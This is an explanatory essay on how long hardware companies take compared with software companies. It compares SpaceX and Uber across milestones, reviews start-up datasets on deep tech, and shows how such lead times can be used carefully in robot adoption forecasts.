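# How long hardware companies take compared with software companies, and how to use the record in adoption forecasts

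## What a lead time is and how forecasters use past cases

A lead time is the number of years between a stated starting event and a stated milestone. The starting event may be a company's founding, a first laboratory test or a first sale. The milestone may be a first profitable year, a stock-market listing, or the point at which a given share of households own the product. Investors and engineers often compare industries by lead time, and many believe that hardware companies take far longer than software companies. Forecasters apply this comparison to young technologies, especially robots.

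Adoption forecasts usually start from a demonstration. An investor or a government planner sees a video of a robot folding laundry, for example, and has to judge when such robots will be common. The video is weak evidence. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, the blogger Steve Newman (2026) warns that it may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene the makers arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet handle. Even an honest demonstration shows only that the robot can do the task. It gives no information about factories, prices, repairs or buyers, so forecasters look instead at how long earlier products took to become common.

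### The usual argument

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) estimates that software takes 20 years or more to spread and that hardware takes even longer. Copying a program costs nothing and needs hardly any supply chain, but many businesses wait to see how others fare, and some do not want to change how they work. Brooks's software example is the operating system Linux, which programmers began in 1991 and Microsoft adopted in 2012. The hardware example is the self-driving car. Brooks first saw a talk in 1987 about one on a freeway outside Munich. In 2026 Waymo, Google's self-driving company, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with the city's other cars.

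Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Hardware companies have taken longer than software companies to reach profit and scale.
2. The technologies that hardware companies sell spread slowly for the same reasons.
3. Robots are hardware, and those reasons apply to them.
4. Robots will therefore take decades to become common.

The argument from slow hardware companies to a date for robot adoption has several steps, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. Whether hardware companies took longer depends on the milestone, which companies are compared, and whether failures are counted. Moving from companies to technologies requires a different record, the years from invention to wide use. To show that robots face the same delays, a forecaster has to list the causes of delay and check whether each applies to the new product, using the histories of earlier robots and self-driving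 cars as a guide. The forecaster needs all of this before estimating a date, and the estimate has to allow for reasons why adoption might be faster than it used to be.

Brooks's two cases show how much a lead time depends on the event chosen as its start. Brooks defines the deployment period as running "from really solidly engineered product to mass adoption". Linux took 21 years from its first code to Microsoft's adoption. The self-driving car is still rare 39 years after 1987, but the 1987 car was a research vehicle, not a solidly engineered product. If the count starts in 2012, when Brooks first rode in a Google prototype on a public highway, the car has had 14 years, which is too few to compare with Linux's 21. Hardware may well be slower than software, but these two cases cannot show by how much. The figure of 20 years for software is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, not an estimate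 from a sample.

### Hardware companies and software companies

A hardware company's main product is a physical object that it designs and either manufactures itself or hires others to manufacture. A software company's main product is code or an online service, which it can copy at almost no cost.

MIT's entrepreneurship teaching page *What is the difference in the time it takes to build different ...* compares how quickly different kinds of start-ups can develop their products. A company with a mobile app can get going in weeks or even days, learn from its first customers and release a corrected version. A company that makes a wearable health monitor may wait weeks just for components, and it needs more money before it has anything to sell. Deep tech start-ups, which build on new science or engineering, are slower still. They may have basic research left to do, and may rely on grants until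 they are ready for venture capital. Slower development makes it plausible that hardware companies take a long time to become profitable, but the page doesn't measure that time, and a company that can revise its app every week may still lose money for many years.

Many firms are part hardware company and part software company. Waymo writes driving software, fits it to cars that other manufacturers build, and sells rides. Brooks names Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as the two companies that will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and both belong to corporate groups that began as online businesses. SpaceX sells internet subscriptions as well as rocket launches, and Uber's app depends on other people's cars. Sorting firms by main product is a workable rule. For a borderline firm, the forecaster can run the comparison twice, counting the firm once as hardware and once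 as software, to see whether the result changes.

### Three clocks

A lead time can be the time a company takes to go from founding to profit, a product from first sale to volume production, or a technology from invention to wide use. Much of the confusion about lead times comes from mixing up these three measurements.

The product clock is the easiest to overlook, because a first sale makes news and gives the impression that the product has arrived. Brooks reports a March 2026 conversation with the head of a company that had sold six single-seat flying vehicles at four million dollars each. The product is on the market, but volume production may be many years away or may never come.

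*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018), a study of energy and consumer products, has the most careful definitions for the technology clock. The count runs from the first laboratory test until the number of units in use, or installed capacity for power stations, first reaches 20% of its peak. Across 13 technologies, the median was 32 years. The flat-screen LCD television was the quickest at 20 years and the car the slowest at 69. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose only technologies that had succeeded.

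A company can mature while its technology stays uncommon. Tesla, whose cars are all electric, reported its first full-year profit for 2020, yet by Brooks's figures electric cars made up less than 8.5% of US car sales in 2025. A technology can also become common without a company maturing. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, put 55 million cleaning robots into homes and then filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Linux runs on billions of phones, but volunteers wrote much of it and gave it away, so its spread did not depend on one company's profits.

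Lead times are also measured from different starting points. Companies often form late in a technology's life, after universities and failed predecessors have done decades of work, so a firm that turns a profit ten years after its founding may be selling a fifty-year-old invention. Brooks allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and more than fifty years of deployment at scale for a technology to reshape the economy. He complains that people "often jump between" these timescales. Someone makes this mistake if they hear that a hardware company took fifteen years to reach profit and conclude that robots will be common in fifteen years, or if they take the 32-year median as the time a start-up's investors will have to wait.

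### The outside view

Once the start and end points of a lead time are defined, a forecaster can estimate it in two ways. The inside view uses the details of the case, such as the plan, the team and the foreseeable obstacles. The outside view instead uses how long similar cases took. These cases are the reference class, and how often or how fast something happened among them is the base rate. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that the inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic.

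The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was part of a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making in Israel in the 1970s. He recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year's work, each member privately estimated how long the draft would still take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

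The base rate is that, out of ten such teams, four give up and six finish in seven to ten years. The chance of finishing within two and a half years, as the whole group had expected, is therefore close to zero, and the chance of finishing within ten years is 60%. A forecast of "seven to ten years" is right only if the team is sure to finish. Fox also rated the team slightly below average, which is a reason to make the forecast a little worse. Kahneman recommends starting with the base rate and then adjusting it for the details of the case.

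The team finished after eight years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. Two other details matter more for lead times. Fox compared the teams from the same stage, so he measured each team's time from the same event. And the team had asked when it would complete the book, but completion alone didn't justify the work, because the ministry had lost interest by then and nobody ever used the book.

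Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which he describes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The forecaster first picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a real comparison. The forecaster then works out how outcomes were distributed across that class and where the new project belongs in the distribution. In practice, this means moving the first guess toward the class average and widening the range around it. Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than their planners forecast, so a planner with an estimate of 100 million should start from about 145 million and needs a reason to go lower.

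The method suits railways because there are many of them and they resemble one another. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to choose for "new and unfamiliar technologies", and that a method based on precedent can miss unprecedented outcomes. Robots raise both difficulties. Forecasters often respond by relying on a single precedent. The financial journalist Zhao Ying (2026), in a Chinese-language report on a Barclays research note, writes that people in the field repeatedly compare humanoid robots with self-driving cars, which went through about a decade of safety reviews and friction with regulators. The comparison may be apt, but a forecaster can't tell from one case how much delays vary or whether that delay was typical.

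### The S-curve

A date for wide use also depends on the path adoption takes. The number of units in use, or installed base, usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off as the market fills. Gross and colleagues summarise several explanations for this shape. In one, most buyers imitate earlier buyers, so each sale leads to more until few non-buyers remain. In another, adoption starts slowly because potential buyers lack information about the product. In a third, firms differ in their aims and skills, so they find the technology worth adopting at different times.

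The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic function, which Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, writes as

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here Q(t) is the number in use at time t, L is the ceiling that number approaches, and e is the constant 2.718. The growth rate k sets how steep the curve is. Growth is fastest at time t₀, when the number in use is half of L. While Q is small compared with L, it grows almost exponentially at rate k, and the ceiling barely affects it.

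That last property causes trouble for forecasters. Suppose that 10,000 machines of a new kind are in use and that k is 0.3 a year, or growth of about 35% annually. After a year, there will be about 13,450 machines if the ceiling is one million and about 13,500 if it is 100 million. No real sales record is accurate enough to show the difference, yet the first curve reaches 20% of its ceiling in about 11 years and the second in about 26.

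Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that the problem is general. Early data give a good estimate of the growth rate but a very poor one of the ceiling and turning point. The researchers simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case numbers as it unfolded. Until the real turning point arrived, the fitted one kept falling close to the date of the forecast, as though growth were always about to slow.

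Wagenvoort found the same bias in simulated adoption data. Standard fitting methods put the ceiling too low, and the bias can persist even after 30% of the curve is visible. Forecasters have often underestimated solar power and electric vehicles too. The optimism that Kahneman and Flyvbjerg describe is found mainly in people planning their own projects, and outsiders who fit a curve to early sales may instead need to adjust their forecasts upward. Wagenvoort also compiled 120 historical growth records and found that, unlike the logistic curve, they were not symmetric. Growth was typically fastest a little before the halfway mark and then took longer to level off, so the logistic formula is an approximation even when its three numbers are right.

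A forecaster with only a few years of sales data has to estimate the ceiling on adoption from something else, such as the number of homes or workplaces that could use the machine, and should state that assumption next to the predicted date.

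## Choosing the start and end points: SpaceX and Uber compared

What the rocket company SpaceX and the ride-hailing company Uber suggest about whether hardware takes longer than software depends on the milestone chosen. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026, 24 years after its founding, while Uber listed in May 2019, after ten. The gap is smaller or even reversed for other milestones. The table gives the year each company reached each milestone, with the years since founding in brackets. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. Net profit also includes the effect of interest, tax and gains or losses on investments.

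| Milestone | SpaceX | Uber | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 2002 | 2009 | |
| First working product | 2008 (6) | 2010 (1) | SpaceX 5 years slower |
| First paying customer served | 2009 (7) | 2010 (1) | SpaceX 6 years slower |
| First year with $1 billion of revenue | 2014 (12) | 2015 (6) | SpaceX 6 years slower |
| First full-year operating profit | 2013 or earlier (11 at most) | 2023 (14) | SpaceX at least 3 years faster |
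| First full-year net profit | 2024 or earlier (22 at most) | 2018 (9) | SpaceX up to 13 years slower |
| Stock-market listing | 2026 (24) | 2019 (10) | SpaceX 14 years slower |

SpaceX took longer than Uber to get a working product, a customer, a billion dollars of revenue and a stock market listing, but it probably made an operating profit sooner after its founding. The entries for its early profits are the least certain, because it published no accounts while it was private.

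### Rockets, NASA and the leaked accounts

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in March 2002 to build cheaper rockets. Its first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed in 2006, 2007 and 2008 before reaching orbit on its fourth launch, in September 2008. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators before its listing, describes SpaceX as the first private company to put a liquid-fuelled rocket into orbit. Falcon 1 last flew in 2009. The much larger Falcon 9, which has carried nearly all of the company's business since, first flew in 2010. The first working product therefore came six or eight years after the founding, depending on which rocket counts.

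The date of SpaceX's first paying customer is also open to interpretation. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the failed flight of 2006. In July 2009, a Malaysian company became SpaceX's first commercial customer to get a satellite into orbit. The table uses 2009, on the view that someone who pays for a failed launch hasn't yet received the product.

NASA's money kept the company going through these years. In 2006 the agency agreed to pay $278 million towards a cargo spacecraft, in instalments that depended on technical progress. In December 2008, three months after Falcon 1's first success, it ordered 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station for $1.6 billion. SpaceX's Dragon capsule made its first delivery there in 2012. The company therefore had substantial income years before it had a dependable product. Musk wrote on its website in May 2011 that SpaceX had been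 profitable every year since 2007, but he gave no accounts to support this. Even if the claim is true, a profit in 2007 would show only that customers were paying for development, because none of SpaceX's rockets reached orbit until 2008.

The most detailed early figures come from internal SpaceX documents for 2011 to 2015, which the Wall Street Journal obtained in January 2017. Nextgov's *SpaceX’s Leaked Finances Show Elon Musk Is Betting Big on Satellite Internet* (2017) mentions small operating profits as early as 2011. The Journal reported two years of small profits before 2015, which would make 2013 the first profitable year. The table therefore uses "2013 or earlier".

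Fox Business' *How Profitable Is SpaceX, Really?* estimates from the Wall Street Journal's chart that SpaceX's 2014 operating profit was perhaps 0.2% of $1 billion in revenue, or about $2 million. In 2015 the company lost $260 million on revenue of $945 million. Nextgov attributes that loss to the June explosion of a Falcon 9 bound for the space station, which halted launches for six months. The explosion can't be the whole cause, because SpaceX had been losing money since at least the beginning of the year, according to Fox Business' *Wall Street Journal Spills the Beans on SpaceX's Big Loss*.

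All these articles rely on the same leaked documents, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and Fortune (2017) reported that SpaceX declined to comment. The loss is still fairly certain, because Musk told reporters soon after the accident to expect a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars. The earlier profits are much less certain, since a small change in accounting could turn a $2 million profit into a loss. The date when SpaceX reached $1 billion in revenue is nearly as uncertain. The Journal reported that revenue fell 6% in 2015, which puts the 2014 figure at about $1,005 million. With 1% less revenue in 2014, SpaceX would have reached $1 billion later.

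### Starlink and the choice of starting event

SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and flew a used one in 2017. Cheaper launches made it practical to build Starlink, a network of satellites that sells internet access. The company began launching the satellites in 2019 and opened the service to customers in 2020. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) lists 2.3 million subscribers in 2023, 4.4 million in 2024 and 8.9 million in 2025. By March 2026 there were 10.3 million.

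The part of SpaceX that runs Starlink made an operating profit of $469 million in 2023. This was very probably its first, because SpaceX says that the business began to earn money consistently only in that year, even before subtracting depreciation and employees' shares. The lead time to that profit depends on when the count begins:

- 21 years from the founding of SpaceX
- 8 years from January 2015, when Google's parent Alphabet and the fund manager Fidelity invested $1 billion in connection with the satellite plan
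- 4 years from the launch of the first satellites
- 3 years from the first service to customers

Each figure is correct for a different question. A forecaster estimating how soon a new product can pay for itself inside an established manufacturer should count from 2015 or later, because Starlink's engineers already had a rocket, a launch site and a workforce that knew how to build space hardware. A start-up has to create the equivalents first, so the years before 2015 matter in forecasting its progress. Forecasts for two nearly identical robots may therefore need different starting events if one robot comes from a large carmaker and the other from a new company.

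Starlink also shows how wrong a company's own plan can be. In the leaked documents that Nextgov describes, SpaceX expected satellite internet to bring in more revenue than launches by 2020 and more than $15 billion in profit by 2025. Customers could not buy the service until 2020, and its operating profit in 2025 was $4.4 billion. But SpaceX exceeded its plan for the number of satellites. It had intended to launch some 1,600 within six years, and nine years later it was operating about 9,600.

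### What the 2026 accounts measure

SpaceX reported a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion for 2025. For 2024 it reported a net profit of $791 million, the first confirmed by audited public accounts. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, which had acquired the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. Because Musk controlled all three companies, SpaceX recast its accounts for earlier years to include the results of the other two, so neither year's result measures the rocket business alone.

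The company still reports an operating result for each line of business, so they can be separated. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the third row is the sum of the first two.

| Business | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (rockets and spacecraft) | −1 | 21 | −657 |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | 469 | 2,006 | 4,423 |
| Space and Connectivity together | 468 | 2,027 | 3,766 |
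| AI (xAI and X) | −3,973 | −1,561 | −6,355 |
| Whole company | −3,505 | 466 | −2,589 |

The rocket and satellite businesses together made an operating profit in all three years. The large loss in 2023 came from a write-down of almost $3.8 billion, most of it for the Twitter brand, which lost its value when Musk renamed the network.

The 2024 net profit is no better as a milestone. That year's operating profit of $466 million was far less than the interest payments of $1.6 billion. SpaceX ended the year in profit because it had $985 million of other income, mainly from a rise in the value of its digital assets, and a tax benefit of $549 million. Without those two items it would have lost about $740 million, so the profit had little to do with selling launches. The 22 years in the first table are only an upper limit, because they run to the first net profit in public accounts.

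The accumulated deficit, which is the sum of all past losses minus all past profits, is even easier to misread as the cost of building a rocket company. Garfinkle and Oreskovic (2026), in *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up*, put it at $41.3 billion as of March 2026, but SpaceX states that it has raised only a little over $9 billion from shareholders since 2002 for rockets and Starlink. In the recast accounts, the deficit was already $28.8 billion at the end of 2022, before xAI existed. Much of that probably came from X. Some may belong to the older businesses, since paying employees in shares adds to a company's losses without using up investors' cash. The later increase is easier to trace, because the deficit grew by $12.6 billion between the end of 2022 and March 2026, while the AI business alone made operating losses of $14.4 billion.

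Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) calls SpaceX "wildly unprofitable" because of its 2025 net loss. That is true of the combined company, though the article also notes that Starlink makes money. Citing the loss as evidence that hardware companies mature slowly would be a mistake, because the figure includes the losses of a social network and an AI developer.

Like its earlier losses, SpaceX's recent profit doesn't measure how well its rocket business is doing. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company made a net profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, its first as a public company. In the same quarter, its AI business, which rents out computing power, outsold Starlink.

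### Uber's two first profits

Garrett Camp and Travis Kalanick founded Uber in 2009, and passengers in San Francisco could order a car through its app the following year. Uber's revenue grew from about $0.5 billion in 2014 to about $2.0 billion in 2015 and $11.3 billion in 2018, according to its 2019 listing prospectus. To grow this fast, Uber entered one city after another, paying drivers bonuses and giving passengers discounts in each. In 2018 it made an operating loss of $3.0 billion.

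For the same year it reported a net profit of about $1 billion. The difference came from gains of about $5 billion on investments. Uber had exchanged its operations in Russia and Southeast Asia for stakes in local competitors, and its shares in the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi had risen in value. Its first full-year net profit therefore came partly from withdrawing from markets, and is little evidence that its service had matured. In 2019 it made a net loss of $8.5 billion.

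Uber made its first full-year operating profit, $1.1 billion, in 2023. By then it had an accumulated deficit of roughly $30 billion, more than three times what SpaceX says it raised from shareholders for rockets and Starlink. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures losses and the other measures money raised, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that a company without factories must need less money to reach profit.

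### Whether Uber is a software company

Like any software company, Uber can copy its app at almost no cost, but every ride requires a car, fuel and a driver's time. When Uber opened in a new city, it could use the same app immediately, but it had to recruit drivers, attract enough passengers to keep them busy and deal with local taxi rules. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Uber's service with non-professional drivers was a transport service, and so subject to national transport law.

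Uber doesn't design or make cars, so it isn't a hardware company either. Drivers pay most of the cost of buying and maintaining the cars. Uber could serve its first customers within about a year because the cars, the roads and the passengers' smartphones already existed. Relying on drivers also helps explain why profit took so long, since Uber had to keep paying to attract drivers who could switch to a competitor. Ordinary software suppliers don't have this expense.

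SpaceX is just as hard to classify. It is the world's largest rocket operator, but the cover of its registration statement lists its industry code as 7370, which US regulators use for computer programming and data processing. A researcher who sorted companies by these codes would count SpaceX as a software company.

The comparison is therefore between a manufacturer that now earns most of its operating profit from internet subscriptions and a transport service that runs on an app. Classifying Uber as something other than software would not help, because the comparison would then include no software company. The early rows of the table can still support the narrow conclusion that a new rocket took six years to work, while a service built on existing cars and phones took one. The later rows depend too much on strategy, competition and investments to isolate the effect of making a physical product.

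### Using output instead of profit

A company's profit depends partly on how much it decides to spend on growth, so profit alone can be a misleading measure of progress. Between 2023 and 2025 SpaceX increased its Falcon launches from 96 to 165 a year, and the mass it put into orbit from 1,210 to 2,213 tonnes. Over the same period its Space business went from breaking even to a loss of $657 million.

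The main reason was Starship, a much larger rocket still in development. The Space business spent $3.0 billion on research and development for it in 2025, and without that expense would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion. This calculation is somewhat generous, because a rocket company must eventually develop new rockets to keep its customers, so part of the research is an ordinary cost of staying in business. But SpaceX chose to speed up the work, and it warns investors that its profits may fluctuate because it puts speed and expansion ahead of short-term margins.

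Uber also became widely used long before it was profitable. It completed its billionth trip at the end of 2015, eight years before its first operating profit. Amazon and Tesla, too, became widely known and used while they were still losing money.

The end point for an adoption forecast should be a milestone of output or use, such as a number of launches a year, active subscribers, completed trips or machines at work, because these measure what is being forecast. They also remain usable despite mergers, tax changes and swings in the value of investments, all of which moved the profits of SpaceX or Uber by billions of dollars.

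A serious objection to dropping profit altogether is that many of Uber's early passengers paid less than their rides cost to provide, and investors covered the difference. Trip numbers in 2015 therefore reflected demand at a subsidised price, and nobody could be sure how much of it would remain at full price. Uber went on to provide more trips in 2023, when it made an operating profit, than in any earlier year, but other subsidised services have shrunk once the money ran out. A forecaster can deal with this by checking whether the price of each ride or machine covers the cost of supplying it. This test is narrower than company profit because it excludes research spending and gains on investments.

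Output figures also need care because a company can be its own biggest customer. Of the 165 Falcon launches in 2025, 122 were internal, mostly to put up Starlink satellites, and 43 were mainly for outside customers. Customer launches rose from 33 in 2023 to 45 in 2024, then levelled off. The total is a good measure of SpaceX's ability to build and fly rockets, but it exaggerates the growth in outside demand for launches. For Starlink, the number of subscribers is a better measure of use. The same problem will arise with a robot maker that uses its robots in its own factories, so a forecaster should count those separately from robots that other firms have bought or rented.

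### What goes wrong when milestones are mixed

Comparing SpaceX and Uber at different milestones can make either hardware or software look faster, so the result isn't evidence about either, even if the dates are accurate. In the first table, SpaceX took 24 years to reach a listing and Uber took nine to reach a net profit, which would suggest that hardware companies mature more slowly. But SpaceX had a working rocket after six years and Uber had an operating profit after 14, which would suggest that hardware companies are more than twice as fast.

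A listing is a particularly poor milestone because a company can delay it for as long as private investors will fund it. SpaceX could have listed many years earlier. By its own count, it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023, so it dominated its industry well before the public could buy its shares.

The error grows when a forecaster uses the number to predict a date. For a robot start-up founded in 2022, adding the 24 years SpaceX took to list gives 2046, while adding the seven years it took to serve its first customer gives 2029. These dates are 17 years apart, though both come from one company's history, and neither is an estimate of when robots will be common. To estimate that, the forecaster has to name a level of use, such as 100,000 robots working for outside customers, and find out how long earlier products took to reach a comparable level from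 a comparable start.

Two companies cannot establish a base rate, even with matched milestones. SpaceX and Uber are famous because they succeeded hugely, and the typical hardware or software start-up may have followed a very different timetable or closed before reaching any of these milestones.

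## What large samples of start-ups show

Consultancies, investors and academics have gathered data on thousands of start-ups. They have found that start-ups built on new science or engineering take more than a third longer than others to increase their revenue, but reach a valuation of $1 billion about as quickly or sooner. This is possible because investors can raise a company's valuation before sales to customers grow. None of the measured gaps is as large as the one between SpaceX, which took 24 years to list on the stock market, and Uber, which took ten.

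### Deep tech and hardware

Most of these studies compare deep tech start-ups with other technology start-ups ("regular" or "traditional" tech). That is not the same as comparing hardware with software, and researchers disagree about which companies are deep tech.

The *Global Deep Tech Report 2026* (2026), from the German venture fund HTGF, covers 13,600 deep-tech start-ups worldwide. It defines them as ventures that typically combine complex hardware with complex software, but the largest group, with 3,900 companies, works on new kinds of AI. Another 2,400 are in medical technology and biotechnology, and 1,600 are in chips and computing. Dealroom's *The 2026 Deep Tech Report* (2026), written by the venture firm Drumbeat Capital, also counts new AI but leaves out biotechnology. Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, uses a list closer to hardware. *First Ever Deep Tech Startup Fundraising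 Benchmarks* (Walker, 2025) gives that list as energy, hardware, medical devices, drugs, biotechnology, space, telecoms and chips, with no mention of AI.

A fast-growing AI company can therefore shorten the average for deep tech in one sample and for traditional tech in another. Drumbeat also drops companies from its count once their technology becomes mainstream, so a very slow company may leave the category before it reaches the milestone.

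HTGF's report also states that deep tech needs roughly 7 to 15 years of research and development before it reaches the market. This range isn't a measurement, so it isn't strong evidence that hardware is slow. The report presents it as a feature that all definitions of deep tech share, but none of the six definitions it quotes gives a number of years. The range can't have come from the report's own companies either, because the 5,000 whose funding the researchers confirmed date from 2015 to 2024, and the oldest were about 11 years old.

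### Time between funding rounds

Start-ups usually raise money in rounds: a seed round, then Series A, B, C and D. Investors tend to wait for signs of progress before they fund the next stage, so the time between rounds is a rough measure of how fast a company is advancing. The consultancy BCG (2023) found that deep-tech companies took on average 25% to 40% longer than other tech companies to get from each round to the next, up to Series D.

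According to BCG, more than 80% of deep-tech ventures build physical products. If the other 20% moved as fast as ordinary tech companies, the physical ones must have been 31% to 50% slower to produce the average. This correction is rough because it assumes the companies BCG timed had the same mix of products.

A forecaster can convert the percentages into years by using the typical time between funding rounds. In *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*, Walker (2026) used 9,843 funding rounds by US start-ups and found a median of 1.9 years from seed to Series A in late 2025. At about two years each, the four intervals from seed to Series D take about eight years, so an extra 25% to 40% adds two to three years.

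Much of the delay seems to come early. McKinsey's *European deep tech* reports that deep-tech ventures often take 12 months longer than traditional ones to get from seed to Series A. Between Series B and Series D, the median time between rounds falls from about 23 months to 20 for deep tech and rises from about 20 months to 23 for traditional tech. McKinsey describes this as an acceleration that often outpaces traditional tech. But if the figures refer to the intervals from B to C and from C to D, they add up to about 43 months for both groups. In that case, deep-tech companies would fall no further behind over this period, but they wouldn't make up the earlier 12-month delay either.

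Gaps of this size also occur between different kinds of software company. Dowd (2025), in *The typical time between VC rounds is shrinking in SaaS and rising in fintech*, reports Carta's figures for the last quarter of 2024. The median company raising a Series A had waited 774 days since its seed round. Subscription software (SaaS) companies waited about 658 days, 15% less than that. Financial technology companies waited 971 days, almost 50% longer than SaaS companies, though both groups sell mainly software and online services. Healthcare companies, which include drug and device makers, waited 760 days.

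The year makes even more difference than the sector. The overall median was 420 days at the end of 2021, when money was plentiful, and it rose by 84% over the next three years, more than the difficulty of building products did. A forecaster who compared hardware companies that raised money in 2024 with software companies that raised it in 2021 would find a large gap, mostly because of the change in capital markets.

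### Revenue

*From Lab to Leader*, another BCG study (Brigl, Heimbach and colleagues, 2024), provides the best evidence on customers. On average, deep-tech start-ups took 35% longer than regular ones to grow from $1 million to $5 million of revenue, and 39% longer to grow from $5 million to $10 million. By the time they reached $5 million, they had used 48% more funding.

If a regular start-up goes from $1 million to $5 million in two years, it grows by about 124% a year. A deep-tech start-up that takes 35% longer needs 2.7 years and grows by about 81% a year, which is still faster than almost any established company.

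Brigl and colleagues' deep-tech group is also a mix of software and physical-product companies, since the examples they name include OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell AI software. If a fifth of the group were software companies growing at the normal speed, the physical-product companies would have taken about 44% longer over the first stretch and 49% longer over the second.

A more serious limitation is that the study measures time only from $1 million of revenue, which leaves out the period when a hardware company is likely to be furthest behind. A company that spent eight years developing a machine and then sold it quickly would count as fast. SpaceX took six years longer than Uber to serve its first paying customer, a difference this measure would miss.

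Funding offers only indirect evidence about that earlier period. McKinsey estimates that deep-tech ventures need up to 40% more money than other start-ups to reach the revenue stage. If they spent at the same monthly rate, they would also need up to 40% more time. They probably spend faster because they have to buy equipment, which would make the delay shorter. The difference in funding is also smaller in Carta's data. Walker adds up the median amounts raised from seed to Series C and gets $81.9 million for deep tech and $75.3 million for software, a difference of 9%.

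### Billion-dollar valuations

According to McKinsey's *Deep tech's speed advantage*, European deep-tech companies that became unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) took an average of five years and seven months to do so. Regular tech companies took seven years and 11 months, so deep tech took 29% less time. The figures cover 13 countries and come from PitchBook, a database of private companies.

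The longer study behind these figures, McKinsey's *Europe’s deep-tech engine could spur $1 trillion in economic growth*, suggests that patents, industrial partners and plentiful venture capital help deep-tech companies to scale quickly. Its definition of deep tech also includes new AI and biotechnology. One of its leading examples is the French AI developer Mistral, which began in 2023 and was worth more than $1 billion that same year. A few companies like this can lower the average time to scale even if no factory opens sooner.

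The age of the group also matters, because a recent group includes only the quick companies. Slower ones of the same age haven't reached the milestone yet. Europe's share of the world's deep-tech unicorns doubled from 4% in 2021 to 8% in 2024, so Europe's group probably includes many recent companies.

Other data show a much smaller difference. McKinsey's *European Deep Tech* (2024) used Dealroom's start-up database and compared medians instead of averages. The median times to a $1 billion valuation were 5.5 and 6 years for the two groups, which McKinsey called "on par". Dealroom also gives five to eight years for deep tech, which it describes as similar to regular tech. The 28-month advantage is therefore less certain than the finding that deep tech reaches this milestone without much delay.

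McKinsey also calculated what share of European start-ups became unicorns. Of about 5,000 deep-tech companies founded since 2010, 31 did so, or 0.62%. The figure for regular tech was 154 out of 28,700, or 0.54%. McKinsey concluded that deep-tech companies were more likely to succeed, but the two rates would have been about equal with 27 deep-tech unicorns instead of 31. Any average time for European deep-tech companies to become unicorns is also probably based on only a few dozen companies.

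A start-up's valuation depends on what investors will pay for a share of its future profits. They can value a fusion company at a billion dollars before it has sold any electricity if they think it may eventually sell a great deal. So a company can have a high valuation after six years even if its product takes 15 to develop. Investors' willingness to fund the wait helps the company survive, but it doesn't make the product ready any sooner.

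### Large exits and stock-market listings

An exit is a sale or listing that lets early investors turn their shares into money. On his blog Coding VC, the investor Leo Polovets used PitchBook data to count large exits by US and Canadian companies founded since 2010. At exits above $500 million, the average company was just under eight years old in traditional tech, just over seven in deep tech and under six in life science, so deep-tech exits came roughly a tenth sooner than those in traditional tech.

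Polovets's deep-tech group includes robotics, manufacturing, clean technology and space, but also cybersecurity, which is largely software. Two of the 13 companies he lists as examples of successful exits, Cylance and SentinelOne, sell security software. He puts AI in the traditional group, but McKinsey would not. He also leaves out companies founded before 2010, which excludes SpaceX and any company that took 15 years or more to exit. The count includes only large exits, so it omits less successful companies.

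He discloses that he is betting his career on these industries, and he calls the figures directionally useful, not precise. They are good enough to reject the claim that successful deep-tech companies usually take twice as long to exit. They are little help in judging how soon those companies had a product. One of his examples, Archer Aviation, went public in 2021, about three years after it began, and had not yet carried a paying passenger in its electric aircraft.

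The gap between exit and product is even larger for drug companies. In *Mythbuster* (2011), the life-science investor Bruce Booth compared venture-backed companies that had listed and found that median times from founding to listing ranged from 7 to 10 years across the technology sectors and life science. He adds that biotech products take far longer to launch than tech products, and that biotech companies often exit years before they have anything on the market.

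Later figures support him. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) compiles US stock-market listings since 1980. From 2001 to 2025, the median life-science company had no sales when it listed, and only 4% of life-science companies were profitable, compared with 32% of technology companies. The companies in an industry can therefore be very slow to produce anything and still list after the usual time.

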